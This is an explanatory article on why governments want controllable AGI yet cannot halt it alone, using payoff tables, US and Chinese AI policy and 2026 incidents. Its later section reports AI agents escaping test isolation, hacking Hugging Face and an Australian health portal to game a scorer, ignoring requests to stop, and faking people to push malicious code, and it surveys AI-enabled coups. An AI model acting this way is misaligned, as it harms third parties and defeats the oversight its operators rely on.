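# Why states want controllable AGI and cannot stop its development alone

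## The dilemma and the terms needed to follow it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all economically and militarily relevant cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. Superintelligence (ASI) is AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost all such work. There is no agreed test for either, and writers set different thresholds for AGI. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) reserves "full" AGI for a system that works at or above top expert level on essentially every cognitive task. OpenAI's definition, which he quotes, is a system that outperforms humans at "most economically valuable work". Several of the world's largest companies are trying to build such systems, and governments now treat the outcome as a matter of national power.

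Their interest comes with a condition. A government that backs AGI development assumes, usually without saying so, that the state which builds the system will be able to direct it and will gain power from it. Aguirre calls this the unstated assumption behind the race between countries, and he thinks it is probably false. For a government that shares even some of his doubt, two claims together make a dilemma:

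1. States want AGI on condition that it stays controllable.
2. A state that doubts the condition will hold cannot end AGI development by its own decision.

The second claim is that a government can close a laboratory on its own soil but cannot stop development abroad, which could still endanger its country. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes the popular version of this argument, "if we don't build it, then they will", where "they" can be China or simply the competing laboratory across town.

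### Control and stopping

"Control" has two meanings here. Technical control is the ability of an AI system's operators to direct, correct and shut it down. Political control is the ability of a state to make those who own and run AI systems obey its decisions. Either can fail without the other, since a firm with full technical control of its system might defy the state, and a firm that obeys the state might be unable to shut its system down. "Loss of control" normally means a loss of technical control, in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot bring them back under it.

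The terms for stopping also need defining. A halt is an enforced stop to training more capable models. A pause is a temporary halt, and pacing means slowing down without stopping. Public appeals have asked for different things under similar names. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) note in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that the open letter of March 2023 called for a six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, whereas the *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 called for a prohibition until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* mentions an example of voluntary pacing, OpenAI's decision in August 2026 to slow frontier development after one of its models hacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

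In a unilateral halt, one state stops AGI development within its reach while others continue. States that agree to halt together need verification, meaning ways to check that the others are keeping the agreement.

### How developers build a model, and who they are

Modern AI systems are neural networks, which are very large collections of numbers, called weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training is the process that sets the weights. The developer chooses data and a numerical score for good performance, and an algorithm then adjusts billions or trillions of weights, a little at a time, to improve the score. Much of the doubt about technical control arises because nobody writes the rules that the finished network follows or can yet work them out from the weights. Aguirre gives the example of GPT-4, which OpenAI trained to produce text accurately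 and which turned out to have many abilities that its trainers had neither intended nor predicted.

Training compute is the total amount of computation used to train a model, usually measured in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. Aguirre puts the leading models of 2024 at roughly 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. He estimates that if everyone on Earth did one calculation every five seconds without a break, they would need around a billion years to do that many. Because training runs of this size require large numbers of specialised chips, legislators can target them with a compute threshold, a limit above which the law bans a run or requires permission for it.

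Running a model after training is called inference, and it takes far less computing power than training. Aguirre roughly estimates that a model of that generation needs 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP per second to handle text at human speed. Hardware that can finish a training run in three months could therefore run between a hundred and ten thousand copies at that speed. Newer systems, which reason at length before answering, use much more computation per task. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, so a halt on training would leave every existing copy in use. Some developers publish their models as "open weights" for anyone to copy, and users can then remove the safeguards by further training.

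Frontier developers, the bodies that train the most capable models of their time, are nearly all private. Universities did much of the earlier work, but private investment overtook public investment around 2018 or 2019 and is now far larger. Aguirre attributes this to the prospect that AGI could replace workers one for one, which turns labour costs, a large share of a world economy of about $100 trillion, into potential revenue. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries. Few of them can afford the chips and staff needed to compete. According to *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), an article in the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala, four American firms released 44 major models in 2026: OpenAI 14, Anthropic 12, Google 11 and Meta 7. The main challengers are Chinese, including Alibaba,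 whose chief executive has announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. A state that wants AGI will therefore mostly depend on a company to build it, which makes political control a practical problem even before any AI misbehaves.

### How capable the systems are, and what people expect

In ten days of November 2026, the three leading American developers all released new flagships, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Fable 5.2 then led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent scorecard, at 65. Anthropic reports that the model scored 74.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of extremely hard questions; in early 2025 the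 highest claims Aguirre had seen were 27% and 35%. In testing, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, and the company lets only approved security customers use it. Results on some tests of practical work are more mixed. Anthropic's own table shows Gemini 4 Carbon leading on AutomationBench with 53.9%, and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's September flagship, scored 59.3% on a test of how well AI agents carry out tasks. Most of these figures come from the vendors, and differences in set-up can change scores considerably. Systems that excel at expert questions but fail a large share of practical tasks do not clearly meet the definition of AGI above, though Rendall and colleagues note that a few researchers think AGI has already arrived and that many expect it within a decade.

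Experts disagree far more about what comes next than about the present. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts their published statements into three doctrines. Under the dominance doctrine, AI takes over AI research, so even a small lead grows on its own, and the leader turns it into weapons that can easily disarm everyone else. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner clearly represents this view. Under the extinction doctrine, which Eliezer Yudkowsky holds, AI advances as fast and becomes as powerful, but its operators lose control and humanity is driven extinct or permanently subjugated. Under the replacement doctrine, which fits Yann LeCun, AI takes over a large share of human tasks but leaves states, markets and the military balance recognisable. The dominance and extinction doctrines therefore differ mainly on whether the operators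 can keep technical control. LeCun has put the probability that loss of control ends in human extinction at zero, Geoffrey Hinton at about 50% and Yudkowsky at more than 95%.

Those percentages are personal judgements with no track record behind them. The classification also comes from interested parties, who work at the campaign group ControlAI and the AI company Conjecture and end their paper by urging international limits on AI. They acknowledge that many experts fit more than one doctrine, and they list Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, under all three. The classification is still useful because each doctrine implies a different answer to whether a state should stop.

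### Four outcomes and how a state ranks them

A state faces four possible outcomes: it gets controlled AGI first, a rival does, someone builds uncontrolled AGI, or nobody builds AGI. The winner's advantage is how much better off the state is in the first outcome than in the second.

Most governments would rank their own controlled AGI highest and uncontrolled AGI at or near the bottom. This ranking alone does not settle what they should do, because each policy can lead to several outcomes. Halting development unilaterally gives up a state's chance of being first and still leaves it with either a rival's AGI or an uncontrolled one.

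Suppose, for illustration, that a state values its own AGI at 100, no AGI anywhere at 50, a rival's AGI at 20 and uncontrolled AGI at −200. If both states continue, there is a 20% chance that control fails, and otherwise each is equally likely to win. Continuing is therefore worth 0.8 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20) − 0.2 × 200, which is 8. If the state stops alone, the rival hurries less and the chance of failure drops to 15%. The lower rows of the table each change one assumption.

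| The state's view | Both continue | It stops alone | Both stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 8 | −13 | 50 |
| Control is certain to hold | 60 | 20 | 50 |
| Uncontrolled AGI is worth −1,000 | −152 | −133 | 50 |
| A rival's AGI is worth 90 | 36 | 46.5 | 50 |

The top row shows the dilemma. This state would much prefer that everyone stop, but it loses by stopping alone. In the model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), two rivals can likewise both gain from mutual restraint when neither is willing to restrain itself alone.

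A state that is sure it can control AGI has no dilemma. It continues development and would reject a joint halt. This is roughly the position of a government that believes the dominance doctrine and trusts its engineers. A state with an extreme fear of uncontrolled AGI has no dilemma either, because stopping is better for it whatever the rival does. The same goes for a state that would lose little if the rival won, perhaps because the rival is an ally that shares the benefits. For a government that accepts the replacement doctrine, the outcomes differ much less, because uncontrolled AGI is not one of them and states are only competing over a valuable technology.

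The frightened state in the third row stops alone only because its halt makes the world somewhat safer. Suppose the rival is just as reckless without competition, so that the danger stays at 20%. Stopping alone is then worth −184 and continuing −152, so even this state continues. A government that fears catastrophe is therefore justified in halting alone only if it also believes that its halt lowers the risk by enough to outweigh what it gives up.

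Some officials may instead rank losing to a rival as worse than disaster. Rendall and colleagues quote a comparison of this view with the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red". A government that holds it may accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AGI. It will never stop alone, however high the risk, but it may still welcome a joint halt.

Researchers also disagree about what the state would do if its rival stopped first. In the top row, carrying on is worth 55 and stopping is worth 50, again taking the danger from a single developer as 15%. That makes the situation a prisoner's dilemma, which *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, examines for the research organisation RAND. If uncontrolled AGI counts as −300, carrying on is worth only 40, and the state would rather keep to a joint halt, provided it trusted its rival to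 do the same. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma of this kind. This matters in practice because good verification might be enough to resolve a trust dilemma, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma someone must also penalise cheating.

All these calculations rest on the assumption that the rival is racing. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is, at least for now. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and little in China's public conduct suggests to them that it is trying to reach superintelligence first. They add that China may feel compelled to race if the American account of a race becomes widely accepted.

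## What governments want from AGI and why they insist on control

Most governments would rank their own controlled AGI above the other three outcomes because they expect AI to strengthen their armed forces, tax base, civil service, intelligence agencies and influence abroad. They describe these hopes in detail in official documents, but for AI in general. Neither *America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025) nor *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (China's State Council, 2025) names AGI as a goal. Both are still a fair guide to what AGI would be worth to a government, because most of the uses they list depend on skilled mental work, which AGI would supply in whatever quantity the available chips allow.

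### What AI would strengthen

In January 2026 the US defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War, ordered all its components to become an "AI-first" fighting force (Department of War, 2026). The order, a memorandum from Secretary Pete Hegseth, started seven projects. One develops AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, to support battle management from planning campaigns to striking targets. Another aims at "turning intel into weapons in hours not years". A third, GenAI.mil, gives three million civilian and military staff access to leading American models.

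An army can do only as much as its analysts, planners and operators have time for, and training more of them takes years. Software that did their work could run in thousands of copies within days. In the *2025 AI Action Plan* (archived by AGORA, 2025), the US administration says that the armed forces must adopt AI aggressively to maintain the country's "global military preeminence". It also wants agreements that give the military priority access to private computing resources in a national emergency.

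Economic growth is the broadest aim. The White House promises an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance at the same time. China's State Council wants adoption of new smart devices and AI agents to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, when the "intelligent economy" should be a major source of the country's growth. It expects the transition to be complete by 2035.

Part of the growth would come through science. Executive Order 14363, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), compares the Genesis Mission in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. President Trump directed the Department of Energy to combine its supercomputers, federal scientific data and AI agents in a single platform. He gave the department 270 days to try to show the platform working on at least one national challenge, from a list covering fields such as fusion energy and semiconductors.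 The mission aims to double the productivity of American science, according to the department's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025).

These governments write little about tax revenue, but a larger economy yields more of it at the same tax rates, so a government can pay for both weapons and pensions. The White House also says that AI will complement Americans' work rather than replace it, and the State Council wants to steer innovation towards fields that create jobs. These aims are hard to reconcile with AGI, which by definition could do most of the work.

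Governments want AI in administration partly for speed and partly for tighter control over the bureaucracy. According to the AGORA text, the US administration wants every federal employee whose work could benefit from a frontier language model to have one. It also wants military offices to hand a task over to AI permanently once they have successfully automated it. The State Council describes officials planning services before citizens ask for them, and AI supervising public tenders. A minister who depends on thousands of officials to carry out a policy has reason to like such tools, since they can report what the officials are doing and may do some of their work.

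Intelligence agencies collect far more than their staff can read or listen to, so the number of analysts limits how closely a state can watch anyone. In the AGORA text, the administration calls today's AI particularly well suited to processing raw intelligence, and it wants data centres that can withstand attack by the most capable foreign states. China's plans reach further into domestic life. The State Council lists early warning for public security among the uses of AI, along with "maintaining and shaping national security". It also wants AI to identify information on the internet precisely and handle risks there in real time. AI analysis of this kind would protect an existing government against organised opposition as well as against spies and criminals.

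The last use of AGI is to gain standing among other states. According to the White House, the country with the largest AI ecosystem "will set global AI standards". In the AGORA text, the administration therefore proposes to export complete packages of American chips, models and software to every country willing to join its AI alliance, because it fears these countries would otherwise turn to rivals. Stanford HAI's *Inside Trump's Ambitious AI Action Plan* describes this as a plan to expand American influence through dependence on American infrastructure. China has a similar purpose but makes a different offer. The State Council calls AI an international public good, promises to help developing countries and wants Chinese open-source projects to gain international influence. In either case, a country that has rebuilt its ministries around another country's models will find it expensive to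 switch.

In the foreword to the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, the responsible minister warns that Britain risks falling behind as the United States and China advance. He wants the country "to shape the AI revolution rather than wait to see how it shapes us".

### What governments mean by control

All these uses require AI that does what the government wants, but governments mean several different things by "control". The table lists the main demands of the two leading powers.

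| Control over | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| The system | Research on understanding and controlling models; tests for national-security risks | Risk monitoring, early warning and emergency response |
| Its content | Federal contracts only for models free of "ideological bias" | Party guidance of online platforms and opinion |
| The firms | Military contracts that permit "any lawful use" | Security assessment and filing; Party leadership of the AI+ programme |
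| The supply | Chip export controls; an American-built computing base | Domestic chips and basic software |

Control over the system is closest to what this reference calls technical control. The American administration treats it as necessary for getting any military benefit from advanced AI. In the AGORA text, the administration concedes that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a given output, and that this unpredictability makes advanced AI hard to use in defence and wherever lives are at stake. It proposes a programme under DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to make models easier to interpret and control.

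Xi Jinping made his best-known demand for control at a Politburo study session in April 2025. According to the official summary, translated as Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), he said that China must "ensure the safety, reliability, and controllability of AI". He called for new laws and for systems to monitor the technology and respond to emergencies. The summary does not describe what an uncontrollable system might do. The Chinese word translated as "safety", *anquan*, covers protection from both accidents and enemies. The State Council lists more specific risks, including opaque models, false outputs and algorithmic bias, but not AI that escapes human direction.

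In the same speech, Xi used "controllable" in another sense when he asked for an "autonomously controllable" base of AI hardware and software, meaning one that China can build and maintain without foreign suppliers. He was speaking after more than two years of American and allied restrictions on semiconductors, as DigiChina's *Xi’s Message to the Politburo on AI* notes. Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy and orderly development of AI* (2025) likewise pairs self-reliance with mobilising resources nationwide. A reader who takes every Chinese reference to controllable AI to be about runaway machines will therefore overestimate Beijing's concern with them. Washington pursues the same kind of control from the stronger position, by denying advanced chips to its adversaries.

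The American and Chinese governments both claim the authority to decide when an AI's answer is politically acceptable. The White House wants federal agencies to buy only from developers whose models are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias", and it wants government evaluators to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. Xi told the Politburo in November 2025 that the Party had strengthened "mainstream values" online and must guide platforms to spread "positive energy", according to Xinhua's *At the 23rd Collective Study Session* (2025). Xi's policy covers what the public reads, while the American rule applies to federal purchasing.

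Control over firms is political control in the sense used here. The Department of War ordered its procurement officials to put "any lawful use" terms into every contract for AI services within 180 days. A developer that forbids certain military uses would have to give up those limits or the contract. The department also wants systems built so that another company can replace a component without the main contractor's help, which keeps any single supplier from dictating terms to it. China's government can rely on more general powers. The State Council puts the whole programme under Party leadership and plans to improve security filing and the management of state investment in AI.

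Britain's aim is more modest. In the same foreword, the minister speaks of working closely with the world's leading AI companies to shape how AI is applied. A country that builds few of the leading systems can do little more than influence how people use them at home.

### Why rulers adopt some technologies and block others

Governments have sometimes refused technology that promised growth. In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) explain these refusals with a "political replacement effect". New technology often weakens the advantages that keep a ruling group in office, so a group that fears replacement may block it even when the country as a whole would gain. They find that elites are most likely to block technology when political competition is limited but their power is under threat. Rulers who face strong competition seldom do so, and neither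 do rulers so entrenched that nobody can remove them.

In a hypothetical example, a ruler gets 100 from the present economy and would get 130 from a modern one, but gets nothing if he loses power. Adopting the new technology lowers his chance of staying in power.

| The ruler's position | Chance of staying if he blocks | Chance if he adopts | Worth of blocking | Worth of adopting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
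| Entrenched | 98% | 95% | 98 | 123.5 |
| Under threat, limited competition | 90% | 60% | 90 | 78 |
| Strong competition | 50% | 45% | 50 | 58.5 |

The entrenched ruler adopts because he risks almost nothing. The ruler in the bottom row also adopts, because he may well lose office anyway and has little security to give up. Only the ruler in the middle row blocks, because the larger economy does not make up for a fall of 30 percentage points in his chance of staying in office. Higher political stakes give him more reason to block. If office also brings him a benefit worth 50 that does not depend on the economy, such as safety from prosecution, his loss from adopting grows from 12 to 27.

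A foreign threat can change the ruler's mind. Suppose a neighbour will conquer the country with a probability of 25% if it stays backward and 5% if it modernises. Blocking is then worth 0.75 × 90, or 67.5, and adopting is worth 0.95 × 78, or 74.1, so the ruler adopts the technology even though he still expects it to endanger him. In the working-paper version, Acemoglu and Robinson (2002) likewise conclude that external threats may reduce the incentive to block. They use the model to interpret the nineteenth century, when Britain, Germany and the United States industrialised while the landed aristocracy in Russia and Austria-Hungary held development back. Russia's later history also fits the point about threats, since it had few railways before the Crimean War and began a large programme of railway building after losing it.

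Without the foreign threat, the ruler in the middle row of the example will adopt once his chance of staying in power afterwards is above 69%, because 0.69 × 130 is about 90. With the threat, 55% is enough. Keeping the new technology in his hands raises that chance, so he has good reason to insist on control. But the foreign threat also means he needs less control before he adopts.

This account helps explain why neither leading power is trying to block AI. American governments face strong competition for office, and the Chinese Communist Party looks well entrenched, although outsiders cannot easily judge how secure its leaders feel. Rivalry between the two countries also discourages both from blocking AI. The model has an important limit when applied to AGI, because it assumes that rulers know roughly how an innovation will affect their position and that any power they lose goes to other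 people. A government considering AGI knows much less about how it would be affected, and an uncontrolled system might leave nobody in charge.

### The dictator's dilemma

George Shultz, then US secretary of state, made a similar argument about computers in a 1985 article in Foreign Affairs. He thought communist governments could either keep out the new information technologies and fall further behind economically, or let them in and weaken their own control over society. Later writers called this choice the dictator's dilemma. Shultz doubted these governments could keep the technologies out for long.

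China's experience contradicted the second half of the prediction. It connected to the internet in 1994 and now has more than a billion users. Its economy has grown enormously, and the Party still governs. The Party filtered foreign sites, made domestic platforms responsible for removing forbidden material and required users to register under their real names. Shultz was probably right that shutting the technology out would have been very damaging, but he did not foresee that a state could adopt it widely while controlling it.

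That control still takes continual work. At the November 2025 session, Xi said the online environment was improving overall, but asked for more central leadership and told officials to put more pressure on platforms. The American analysts who published a translation of Xinhua's report conclude that the Party still worries about losing control of online discussion, but that Xi seems to see AI as more of a help than a threat to that control.

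This record may encourage Chinese leaders to expect the same success with AGI, but the comparison only partly supports that expectation. To control the internet, the Party had to control people and companies, because the filters and servers could not resist their operators. China has shown great skill at this kind of political control, which it would need if a developer of AGI became too powerful. But its success is very little evidence that engineers can keep technical control of a system more capable than they are.

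### Whether governments act as if control matters

Some official statements suggest that governments care much less about control than the argument so far implies. Hegseth's memorandum for the Department of War is the clearest example. He tells the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how well an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend. He wants the department to use the newest models within 30 days of their public release. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" may waive any requirement not set by statute, and he expects it to find obstacles in testing, among other areas. In a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said "we are blowing up these barriers".

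The president's own order has a similar gap. In the Federal Register text, he asks for laboratories in which AI directs experiments with the help of robots. The safeguards he requires cover classified data, supply chains, cybersecurity and the vetting of the platform's users, but not the risk of a system acting outside its instructions.

The same administration has also called for work on AI risks. Its Action Plan, published six months before the memorandum, contains the research programme on controlling models. In the AGORA text, the plan also directs government evaluators to test frontier systems for dangers such as cyberattacks and help with biological weapons, and asks agencies to prepare for AI failures that affect critical services. Hegseth does not deny that misaligned AI is a risk, but he judges it smaller than the risk of being slow. A government might agree with him and still prefer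 systems it can control.

The deadlines indicate priorities better than the general statements do. The memorandum gives officials 90 days to write benchmarks for the political objectivity of models and 180 days to secure "any lawful use" terms from suppliers, but it sets no deadline for measuring alignment. The State Council sets numerical targets for adoption, but its section on security contains no numbers or dates. These documents are public, and the memorandum's classified annexes might contain stricter rules. But requirements for contractors and agencies would normally appear somewhere in the published orders, as the requirements on speed do.

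Both governments also encourage developers to publish open models. The White House sees "geostrategic value" in American models that become global standards, and the State Council also wants Chinese projects to spread. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, neither the firm nor the state can recall them. A government that put technical control first would hesitate to support this for its most capable models. The American and Chinese governments accept this loss of control in exchange for influence, at least at present levels of capability.

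The evidence therefore suggests that states insist on some kinds of control more than others. They press hard for control over firms, content and supply, where they know what they want and have officials who can enforce it. They also want technical control, but they mostly fund research on it or assume that it will be there, much as Aguirre says of the race in general. One reason, illustrated by the example of the threatened ruler, is that fear of a rival makes a government settle for less control than it would otherwise demand. Officials may also believe that the engineers will solve the problem. A joint halt would remove much of the fear but would do nothing to change that belief.

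## How AGI could weaken or replace the state

If technical control fails, contrary to what governments assume, an AI system could escape their direction and take power from them. Even if technical control works, governments might lose power to a company or faction that controls the system. A state could also decline without anyone seizing power, because AGI would make it less dependent on its citizens' work and less able to fund itself by taxing them.

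### When technical control fails

To endanger a state, an AI system would have to pursue an aim its operators did not intend, gain access to computers or accounts outside its task, and keep that access after people tried to shut it out. To displace a government, it would then have to control something the state cannot do without, such as the payment system or military communications. Incidents in the summer of 2026 provide good evidence about the early steps but almost none about the later ones.

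The largest incident began when OpenAI tested AI agents on hard hacking problems. The company meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got online anyway, compromised some of OpenAI's research systems and, from 11 to 13 July, broke into Hugging Face, the platform where developers share models and data. They ran code on dozens of its servers, took full control of one, and obtained limited private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, which ran with fewer safeguards than its public products.

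Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, then examined the agents' transcripts. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected it to help the group.

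The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. OpenAI had included 198 problems, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved, and these account for 93% of the problems the agents discussed. The agents had found a way to produce correct answers by cheating, but they feared that the scorer would check how they had got them. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing. In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

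Hundreds of agents did something that would be a serious crime if humans did it, for the sake of a test score. Their actions don't look like a bid for power, but they should still worry a state that fears losing control. A system can damage a government without having any ambitions about it, if something the government relies on stands between the system and its goal.

The delay in noticing is at least as worrying. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the managers who dealt with a related outage in early July did not understand what was happening. After attacking Hugging Face, the agents returned to OpenAI's own networks and gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the break-in. OpenAI then stopped the test runs, secured the model's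 weights and later paused some of its training.

Whether this counts as loss of control depends on the definition. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, called it one of several "significant loss of control events", according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. The same article reports that a United Nations scientific panel defines loss of control as humans being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. OpenAI could not direct or constrain these agents for more than a week because it did not know what they were doing. Once it knew, it could stop them. This report uses loss of control to mean that people cannot bring the system back under control. Under that definition, the incident was a temporary failure of technical control, not a loss of control.

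The outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at 7 to 13 July. Their agreement with the company excluded how good its safeguards were and how it planned to repair them, so their work is strong evidence of how the agents behaved but not of how well OpenAI would contain them next time. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, and that its production set-up can make such behaviour over 100 times rarer. Both figures come from its own tests, which it ran with hindsight.

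Similar behaviour appeared in another laboratory's models within two weeks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

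In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, and its staff ended every run within an hour of the alarm.

AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access, so they did not escape from anything. It had also switched off the developers' filters against misuse, as testers commonly do when measuring the most a model can do. In a number of runs, AISI had misconfigured the exercise, so the agent believed it could not succeed within the rules. But some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed for the intended solution. AISI does not yet know when the agents understood that their targets were real, or how often such behaviour would occur outside a test.

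In a third case, the agent was doing ordinary research, so its behaviour is harder to attribute to the artificial conditions of a hacking test. On 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was looking up public spending on medicine when a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurer, blocked its access to some information, and the agent broke in. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) describes the breach as possibly the first known hack of a government website by an AI agent. The agent obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI found no sign that it had seen patient records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor" in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, and the portal was an old system that held nothing sensitive.

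Australia's government learned of the breach from OpenAI, 83 days after it happened. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later agreed before a parliamentary inquiry that the breach might otherwise have gone undiscovered. By then OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, some of it non-public. It had warned more than 100 organisations worldwide of "misaligned agent activity" by 26 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026), though most of them may have suffered no harm.

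None of these agents came close to threatening a state. Their victims were a software platform and a neglected statistics server, and one determined volunteer defeated the attempted fraud. At Hugging Face, the agents got in each other's way and ignored each other's requests to stop. They also ran on computers owned by the people trying to stop them, who could easily switch them off once they decided to. To survive a shutdown, a system would need computers elsewhere and money or helpers to keep them running, and no agent in these incidents secured any of these.

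This objection is sound for the agents of mid-2026, but it depends on two things that are changing, one of which is the agents' skill. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in September that a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet within six to twelve months, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. This is an untested forecast by the head of a competing laboratory. In a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, an investigator of the Hugging Face attack calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

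The other factor is how much access agents have, which governments decide. An agent that misbehaves in a statistics portal can do little damage, but one that helps to manage battles, a use the US Department of War intends, could do a great deal. AISI said of its near misses that the margin was sometimes narrow and depended on human vigilance. An organisation that introduces agents to reduce the need for human attention will have less vigilance to rely on.

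Officials may also struggle to tell a real loss of control from a false alarm. The Australian government missed an intrusion for months. In November 2026, disruptions hit Microsoft, the US aviation regulator, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase. Within days, the US homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, repeated on television a contact's belief that superintelligence could be responsible, although he was almost certain there had been no cyberattack. IBTimes UK reports more ordinary causes, including a router installation and a software bug.

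The incidents make it unreasonable for a government to take technical control for granted, but they do not establish that an AI system could hold out against a state determined to shut it down. In the illustrative calculation for the dilemma, the chance of failure should therefore be above zero, but it could still take a very wide range of values.

### When somebody else holds the controls

If an AGI does exactly what its operators tell it, the state's position depends on who those operators are. They could be a rival state, a private company, or a few people inside the government.

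Political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the AI developer Inflection AI, argue in *The AI power paradox* (2023) that AI companies have become geopolitical actors with a kind of sovereignty over their own systems. They call this order "technopolar". Outside China, a handful of firms decide what the models can do, who may use them and for what purpose. Only these firms understand most of what they have built, so a government that wants to regulate them must first ask them how their products work.

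The risk to the state grows once a government relies on AI for its own work. A ministry that has replaced most of its analysts with a company's models cannot easily stop using them, because the analysts have left and nobody has trained new ones. The company can then raise its price, refuse certain uses, or let its own interests influence the models' advice. Ministers would still make the decisions, but the supplier could limit their choices without any change in the law.

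Bremmer and Suleyman think the AI revolution would "take place outside government" even if a few firms did not stay ahead, because cheap, widely available open models would pass power to many smaller users. They make an exception for China, which has integrated its technology companies into the state. For other countries, they recommend that companies attend international summits and sign AI agreements alongside governments. Suleyman ran such a company, so this recommendation suits his interests, though it may still be right.

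The Medicare breach is a small but concrete test of their claim. Documents released by the Australian government, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* arranges into a timeline, suggest that the government depended on OpenAI in some ways. A senior official at the agency that runs Medicare planned to ask OpenAI to agree that neither side would publish anything about the breach without the other's consent. The government was in effect preparing to negotiate with a foreign company over news of a break-in to its own server. It also needed OpenAI's engineers to explain what their agent had done. Yet OpenAI's chief strategy officer travelled to Sydney to answer a parliamentary committee, told it that the company's response "was not good enough" and said OpenAI would welcome mandatory reporting of such incidents. OpenAI behaved more like a large firm that had embarrassed an important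 government than like a sovereign power.

States also have a monopoly on legitimate force, which is the main reason to doubt that a company could replace one. Police can arrest a chief executive, and soldiers can occupy a data centre. A company also needs courts to enforce its contracts and a currency in which to earn its profits, so most firms would find it easier to influence a state than to replace it. Influence is therefore the more plausible danger from companies, and force is a poor remedy for it because ministers who depend on a supplier are reluctant to send in the police.

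A state's monopoly of force also ends at its border. Australia can question an American executive who chooses to come, but it cannot occupy a data centre in Texas. Bremmer and Suleyman point out that the vast majority of countries lack the money and knowledge to compete and will get frontier AI only through their relations with a few companies and states. These countries are certain to rely on systems that someone else owns.

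A state's armed forces cannot protect it from people who already command them and want to seize power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, examines how AI could make such a seizure easier. Anyone trying to take over a state has needed the cooperation of many soldiers, officials and technicians, some of whom could refuse. AI that does their work removes that need. The paper warns about AI systems that openly obey one leader, systems secretly trained to serve one person, and small groups that keep the strongest capabilities to themselves.

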